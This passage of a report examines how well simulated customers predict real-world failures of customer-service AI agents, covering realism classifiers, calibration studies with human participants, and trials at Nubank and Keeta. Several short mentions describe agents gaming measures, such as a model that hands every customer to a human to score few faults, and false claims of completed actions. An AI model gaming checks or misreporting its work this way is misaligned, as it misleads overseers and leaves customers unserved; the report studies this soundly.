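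### Whether passing as human makes a better test

The evolved customers look human largely because of the length of their messages. In one version of the classifier, the share of very short messages, the average length and the variation in length make up about two thirds of the weight. A simulated customer could therefore score well by writing short messages of varying length, even if it accepted every mistake the agent made.

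The two measures of resemblance can also give different results. On WildChat conversations, the classifier scored the evolved users at 0.990 out of 1 for human-likeness and real people at 0.989. But the evolved users' average $D$ score was 49.7, far below people's 81.4. The evolved users had learned to score well on this classifier without acquiring most of people's habits.

Some of the evolved instructions could make the test less reliable. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a fleece jacket for a red one with a half zip. One persona, a frustrated retired teacher, scored 0.975 for human-likeness. Its instructions tell the customer to "forget" the half zip and to misspell the email address. These instructions come after a general rule that the customer's goal must not change, so the result depends on which instruction the model follows. If the customer never mentions the zip, the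 agent will send the wrong jacket even if it makes no mistake. Another persona for the same task, a meticulous clerk who writes formally, scored 0.25, although some real customers are like that.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index, tested whether realism scores fall when simulated users are deliberately made worse. They did this in ten ways, for example by changing the users' goals or telling them to approve broken work. The simulated users worked with agents on things like web apps and games, rather than customer service, in replays of real sessions.

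Three existing sets of measures detected only five or six of the ten. One set, from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, checks whether a user stays consistent with an assigned goal, profile and knowledge. When all the users in a group approved broken work, the best of these measures rated the normal group higher only 1% of the time. The conversational part of the User-Sim Index rated the normal group higher 55% of the time, little better than chance.

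Stopping conversations too early could make simulated users look more realistic. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting their conversations short brought their message counts closer to those of real users, but it also left less time to discover what was wrong.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults. The measure for detecting users who approve broken work was perfect when every user in the group did so, but no better than guessing when half of them did. The researchers also compared six kinds of simulated user, and the kind that behaved most like real users was not the one that best reproduced their ranking of the agents.

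Trait steering deliberately gives a simulated customer one strong, difficult trait, instead of imitating a typical customer, to test whether the agent copes. In *Impatient users confuse AI agents* (2026), He, Kumar and colleagues developed customers of this kind, and *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested its agents against four types: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. Before any training, the retail agent succeeded in 65% of tasks with the default customer and in 15% to 22.5% with the four difficult types.

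Few real customers are that consistently difficult, yet the agents' results with these simulated customers were closer to their results with people. The figures below are the agents' success rates on airline and retail tasks combined.

| Customers | Agent trained on default customers | Agent trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulated | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Four difficult traits, average | 31.7% | 34.1% |
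| People | 29.5% | 36.4% |

Tests with the default simulated customer showed no difference between the agents, while tests with the difficult ones and with people both favoured the agent trained on the mixture. The comparison is rough because the people attempted 30 tasks and the simulated customers 60, the agents in the two tests may not have been identical, and the suggestion cards encouraged some of the people to be difficult. The match in the overall level may well be a coincidence. Still, the exaggerated customers exposed weaknesses that did not appear with cooperative ones.

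The right simulated customer therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. To find errors, a company can use unrealistically impatient or confused customers, as long as they keep to the task's goal and someone checks that the agent was at fault. To estimate how often the agent will fail with real customers, it needs simulated ones who disclose information and react to mistakes about as often as real ones do. Reactions are easy to measure directly, though the word lists don't measure them. The kettle shop could have its agent deliberately offer credit for a toaster to both simulated customers and paid participants, then count how many people in each group object.

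## Whether simulated tests predict failures in deployment

Suppose the kettle shop runs 1,000 simulated conversations and its agent makes an error in 120 of them. The shop could draw any of four conclusions:

- The agent has real bugs that are worth fixing.
- Real customers run into the same kinds of error.
- This version of the agent is better than another one that made 180 errors.
- The agent will fail about 12% of real customers.

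Any of these can be true without the others. If the two versions fail 3% and 5% of customers in live service, the simulation ranked them correctly but overstated both failure rates roughly fourfold. Or the live failure rate might be 12%, as in simulation, but the failures might be missing credits rather than the wrong facts seen in simulation.

### Finding real bugs

Bugs are the easiest of the four to confirm because a developer can reproduce them, even if the customer who triggered them was unrealistic. Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares, for example, was wrong no matter who asked. *VISTA* reports that, in tests with simulated customers, a shopping agent made up web addresses by putting a product's title between "www." and ".com". The agent also lost track of a conversation after a failed tool call and greeted the customer again.

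The failure rate from a test designed to find bugs doesn't predict how often a chatbot will fail in deployment. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), assistants built on six models failed in 19.2% of conversations with ordinary simulated users and in 82.7% with simulated users who probed for weaknesses. The probing users exposed 2,394 distinct failing conversations, against 1,084 for the ordinary ones, in about half as many attempts. They are better for debugging, but real drivers shouldn't be expected to have trouble 82.7% of the time. SAGE's long bug lists don't predict how often customers will have trouble either.

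A simulated customer's mistake can also look like a chatbot bug. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a test in which 137 of 500 workflows failed with an ordinary simulated user and 34 failed with an improved one. The assistant caused few of these failures, since it chose the right tool 99.98% of the time and the right details 99.67% of the time. About half of the ordinary user's deviations were lapses such as skipping a step or doing tasks out of order. A tester who blamed the assistant for every failure would have put its failure rate at 27% with the ordinary user and 7% with the improved one.

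Simulated customers aren't always this unreliable. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two people with customer-service expertise checked 194 simulated conversations. They found only 4 in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have stopped even a perfect agent from succeeding.

### The same tasks with people

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulated customers give the right failure rate, using a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of nearly 9 points. The agent may have done best with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable or because it had seen the tasks in training, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

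They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each participant attempted 4 of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. These levels are the difficulty groups in the calibration error:

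$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates in group $i$ with people and with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is that group's share of the human conversations.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. In the hardest group, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. In the group where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21.0 points. If all six groups have equal weight, the other four gaps average just under 10 points.

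The formula uses absolute differences, so an underestimate in one group can't cancel an overestimate in another. They do cancel in the agent's overall success rate, which was 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with these participants. The simulated tests would therefore have given a company a nearly correct overall rate for this mix of tasks, but a badly misleading picture of which tasks were safe to hand to the agent.

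### Gaps that the method creates

Part of the 15.1 points arises because the researchers used the same five runs to group the tasks and to calculate their simulated success rates. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs and being put in the 0% group. People will then do better on it than the simulation predicted, even if the simulated customers behave exactly like them. For the same reason, people will do worse than predicted on the tasks grouped as easiest.

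To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that the simulated customers are perfect and that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Tasks with $c$ successes in five runs then have an average true success rate of $(c+1)/7$.

| Successes in five runs | Simulated rate | Expected rate with people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
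| 2 | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 |

The average gap is 8.6 points, so a perfect simulation would have a calibration error more than half as large as the one Seshadri and colleagues found. The true figure is probably lower, because GPT-4o tended to succeed at a given τ-bench task either almost always or almost never, but chance also adds some error when each group has only three tasks.

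The effect can't explain everything, because it predicts 57% success with people in the fourth group, but the agent got 39.0%. The overestimate on moderately hard tasks is therefore more convincing than the underestimate on the hardest ones, although the overestimate is based on three tasks. Running new simulations after grouping the tasks would have removed the effect.

The same noise affects a later experiment in the paper. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite and ran each task five more times, 11 of the 18 tasks changed group. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But a task with a true success rate of 50% has only a 25% chance of getting the same number of successes in two sets of five runs, so many tasks would have changed group even with the same prompt. Limiting politeness also appeared to improve calibration for Indian and Kenyan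 participants and worsen it for Nigerian ones, but the changes in grouping may account for much of that.

### Whose failure rate

The simulated success rate of 50.0% was close to the agent's actual rate with white Americans who spoke Standard American English (50.6%), but well above its rate with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure is based on only 22 people.

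The calibration error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. This partly overlaps with the earlier finding, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

The cause isn't clear. Both groups wrote messages of similar length and politeness, but the agent made a tool call with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with the Black participants and 25.2% with the white ones, so it may have misread the Black participants' messages more often. Since the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, other differences between the groups could also matter. A company that tested only with these simulated customers would not have detected the 11-point gap.

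### The right rate for the wrong reasons

Simulated customers also brought out a different mix of errors. The table gives the share of conversations with each kind of error, and a conversation can have more than one.

| Error | Simulated customers | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
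| Extra action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Wrong output | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

With simulated customers, the agent failed to tell the customer a required fact about as often as it got a tool call wrong. With human customers, it omitted required facts about half as often, and missing actions became more common than omitted facts. A developer who set priorities by the simulated test would have spent too much time on what the agent tells customers and too little on the actions it fails to take.

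Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the conversations with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with humans. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated-customer conversations and 62.2% of the human ones.

If these shares hold for all the failures, the agent alone caused about 24% of the simulated conversations to fail, and 13% of those with American participants. The overall failure rates were similar, at 50% and 55%, but failures that the developers could fix were nearly twice as common in the simulation. Some of the human customers' errors may come from careless role-playing, so even the results with human participants may not match live service.

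Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that simulated customers can come close to reproducing an agent's success rate with humans while giving the wrong share of failures caused by the customer. They compared several kinds of simulated customer with 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected, in which a GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 61% of the time. When GPT-5.4 Mini played customers with RealUserSim's profiles, the agent's success rate was within 5 percentage points of that figure, but the share of failures that were the customer's fault was 38 points away from the human figure. With no persona, the success rate was off by 9 points and the share of failures that were the customer's fault by 8.

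Realistic personas didn't help much either. The evolved personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which readers had mistaken for people, gave success rates that were off by 22 points with GPT-5.4 Mini and 34 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, compared with 9 and 21 for the same models without a persona. Kantharuban and Mueller had to adapt the rival methods to their own set-up, which may have made those methods less accurate. Their own method turns a real conversation into a list of numbers and then into written instructions. It was off by 9 to 12 points with those two models, but by more than 30 with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, which was more accurate without a persona.

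Both of these studies held the agent constant, so neither shows whether tests with simulated customers would identify the better of two agents. A simulated customer biased toward one agent could distort that comparison while seeming just as realistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately created such a bias by telling simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. None of the three existing sets of measures they tried detected the bias, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks. They could detect it by comparing the simulated ranking with one based on real users' reactions. The risk is greatest when a company is choosing between models and uses one of them to simulate the customer.

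### Snowglobe and Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with records of how each of several versions of one agent had performed with real customers at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil. The agent, Card Delivery, helped customers who were waiting for a bank card. The simulator was Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's sixteen authors work.

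Snowglobe builds a test in five steps.

1. It reads a description of the agent and the definitions of its tools. The tester can add instructions about what to focus on, and past conversations from which Snowglobe learns common requests and writing styles.
2. It works out what customers might want, what data they would have and how the tools depend on each other.
3. A coordinating program spreads the conversations over different requests and styles. It gives each persona an objective, a partial record of its situation and a plan for how that record should change.
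4. The persona talks to the real agent. When the agent makes a tool call, Snowglobe intercepts it and a language model writes a plausible result.
5. The conversation ends when the persona reaches its objective, when the objective looks unreachable, or at a limit on length.

These mocked tools have no database behind them, so Snowglobe relies on rules to keep their answers consistent. If a card was in the post on the first lookup, it should still be in the post on the second unless something has happened in between. Using mocked tools keeps the test away from customers' data and prevents it from sending out real cards.

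Mocking the tools also prevents the test from finding faults in the bank's other software, such as slow responses or updates that never reach the database. The Instagram takeovers came from a fault of this kind, and a mocked tool would have hidden it. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave such faults to other tests.

The researchers used half of a set of 8,000 real conversations to configure the simulators. They compared the other half, 1,000 for each of four versions of the agent, with 250 simulated conversations per version. A GPT-4.1 Mini judge marked every conversation as a pass or fail on five points. Three concerned how the agent handled replacement cards, the customer's input and delivery data, and two concerned whether it was concise. The score is the average of the five failure rates.

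The team also built a simpler simulator to test whether Snowglobe's complexity was necessary. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and another made up the tool results, using the same kinds of background material and the same mix of scenarios as Snowglobe.

| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
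| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

These figures give a wordy reply the same weight as a mishandled card, so they don't measure the share of customers the agent failed. The same judge marked all three columns, so the comparison tests the simulated customers and tools but not the judge.

### What four versions can establish

Snowglobe identified the best version and the worst, but swapped versions 1 and 3. The correlation between its scores and the real ones was 0.74. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order and divides by the total. Four versions make six pairs, and Snowglobe got five of them right:

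$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Four versions are too few for this result to be strong evidence. There are only 24 ways to rank them, and 4 of those have at most one pair in the wrong order, so a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The correlation is no more reliable. By a standard approximation, a value of 0.74 from four points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.77 and 0.99. The same value from eight versions would be unlikely to arise by chance.

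Alcobaça and colleagues resampled the simulated conversations many times. Version 4 came out best in 97% of the samples, and version 2 came out worst in all of them. This is good evidence that more conversations with these four versions would still put version 4 first and version 2 last, but it doesn't show how Snowglobe would rank a fifth version.

Snowglobe's simulations also gave poor estimates of how much the failure score changed between versions. From version 1 to version 2, the real score rose by 2.9 points and the simulated score by 22.5. From version 1 to version 3, the real score fell by 4.5 points, while the simulated score hardly changed. A team that relied on Snowglobe would have greatly overestimated how much worse version 2 was and missed the improvement in version 3.

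The simple simulator did much worse. It ranked the best version last and ordered only two of the six pairs correctly, for a Kendall's τ of −0.33. Three of its scores are so close that their order is mostly noise, but noise doesn't explain why it overstated version 4's failures by 16 points. Giving a strong model the company's documents was not enough to predict failures accurately here. The two simulators differ in several ways, so it is unknown which part of Snowglobe made the difference.

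### Customers who write too much

Snowglobe's ranking was roughly right even though its simulated customers wrote much more than Nubank's real ones. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words in the whole conversation, compared with 111 for simulated customers, and 89.0% of real customers wrote no more than 50 words, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Real customers typically sent three messages and simulated customers six. Almost a quarter of real customers sent only one message, while a quarter of simulated customers reached the limit of eight.

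A simulated customer who explains the problem at length gives an agent far more information than a real customer who writes only "where's my card". If the agent handles the short message badly and the real customer leaves, tests with the simulated customer may never show that failure.

Nubank also ran a blinded test in which seven of its experts read 100 conversations with version 4, half of them real, and guessed which were real. They correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones, or 77% overall. A rule that called a conversation simulated whenever the customer wrote more than 50 words would have done better, with about 83% correct across all four versions.

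### Two live trials

Nubank later used Snowglobe while developing Card Management, a successor that handles more kinds of card request. The team tested five versions in simulation and had a judge look for unnecessary transfers to a human representative. The rate was 22.4% for the first version, between 28.8% and 34.0% for the next three, and 16.0% for the fifth. If each version had 250 conversations, as before, the difference between the first and the fifth could be due to chance. The team had also revised the fifth version's instructions using simulated examples, so some of the improvement may be specific to the simulator.

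In a live trial, Nubank then compared Card Management with Card Delivery on two measures. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finish without asking for a human representative. The transactional net promoter score uses Nubank's survey after the conversation, and is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

The second trial replaced the model inside Card Management. The team had screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chosen the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, this model failed to retrieve information properly 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing GPT-5.2 agent. The team reduced these failures by rewriting the instructions before the trial.

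| Live trial | Change in self-service rate | Change in net promoter score |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Qwen3.5 against the existing model | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The gains are large, and only the change of −1.21 could easily be due to chance. Nubank ended up with better agents, but the trials don't show how much simulation contributed. Card Management differed from Card Delivery in its range of tasks as well as in how the team had developed it, and a team without Snowglobe might have built an equally good agent.

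The trials don't test Snowglobe's rankings either, because no real customers used the rejected versions. They can't show whether the second version of Card Management would have done as well as the fifth. A trial comparing the two would have been much more informative about the simulator, though less attractive to a bank.

False claims of success could raise the self-service rate unless Nubank checks its records, because a customer who believes such a claim has no reason to ask for a human representative.

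Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development became 4.8 times faster, from 21.2 days per version with Card Delivery to 4.4 with Card Management. The later team could build on the earlier agent, so simulation may not explain the whole speedup. But it plausibly helped, since 100 simulated conversations take under ten minutes. The screening also caught some plain bugs, including a set-up that lacked the software for reading the model's tool calls.

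### Keeta's six versions

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a more carefully built simulator at Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The team wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in its customer-service agent with a smaller model of its own.

Unlike Snowglobe, Keeta's simulator keeps a full record of each order. Only an executed action or the passage of time can change the record, so it stays the same if an agent says it has refunded a meal but hasn't. The simulated customer knows only what a real customer would have seen. For example, if the system lists an order as delivered, the customer objects that nothing came only after the agent has told them the order's status. A program derives the test's 559 cases from the company's written policy.

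These are good design choices, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet compared the simulator with live service. They say they still need to compare customers' behaviour, conversation length, the agent's tool calls and the kinds of failure. Nubank's simulator looks cruder, but more is known about its errors.

The paper does give simulated and live results for six versions of the model, which allow a rough check. In the table, the pass rate is the share of simulated cases that the agent handled correctly, and the bad-case rate is the share in which reviewing models confirmed a fault. The combined score is the average of the pass rate and 100 minus the bad-case rate. The last column shows the difference in live customer satisfaction between Keeta's model and GPT-5.4 over the same period.

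| Version | Pass rate | Bad-case rate | Combined score | Live satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

The combined score puts 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order as live satisfaction, for a Kendall's τ of 0.73. That is better than Snowglobe's result and would be unlikely by chance. But the combined score rose with every release, so the version number predicts satisfaction exactly as well. A simulator needs to detect releases that make things worse, but version 1 did better than version 0 on every simulated measure while its live gap to GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 points to 8.0. Few customers left ratings in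 the early periods, so the wider gap may be due to chance.

The pass rate alone ranks only 9 of the 15 pairs correctly, a τ of 0.2. It fell in version 5, which had the best live result.

Relying on a single measure is risky, as one of Keeta's failed experiments shows. A different training method produced a model that passed customers to a human representative in its first reply. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, lower than that of any version in the table, because it did almost nothing that could go wrong, but its pass rate was only 15.1%.

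### Comparisons with live experiments elsewhere

Online shops and recommendation services have tested simulators against more live experiments, although their simulated users browse and click rather than ask for help. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) reports testing a simulator against 55 past trials, each comparing several ways of recommending items. The researchers simulated each person in a trial using only information from before it began, then measured how well the simulated numbers of page visits correlated with the real ones. Their simulator had a higher correlation than its rivals. One lucky ranking affects the result much less with 55 trials than with four versions of an agent.

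*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a single trial of two ways to rank products on a large Asian shopping platform. It repeated the comparison with eight simulators and compared the simulated change in clicks with the real one.

| Simulator | Simulated effect as a multiple of the real one |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no special training | 0.004 |
| Five trained on shopping behaviour | 0.02 to 0.71 |
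| GPT-6 Sol | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.15 |

All eight simulators got the direction of the effect right, though with only two options a random guess would be right half the time. Their estimates of its size varied widely. One found almost no effect, and another put it at more than twice its real size. The team's own simulator, which had learned from real sessions on the same platform, did best. The two GPT-6 models exaggerated the effect, so general ability wasn't enough. As with Snowglobe, a company could have used most of these simulators to choose between the two options but not to forecast how much it would gain.

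A comparison with past trials also leaves room for adjustment, because the researchers already know the results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem in its test of a program that predicts how engaged people will be with an AI assistant. The researchers fixed the program's predictions before any user saw the new version, and kept dated records to prove it. The program scores conversations rather than simulating customers, but the same procedure would work for a simulator. Nubank or Keeta could record a simulated score for every candidate before release, then give a small share of customers a few low-ranked versions that look harmless.
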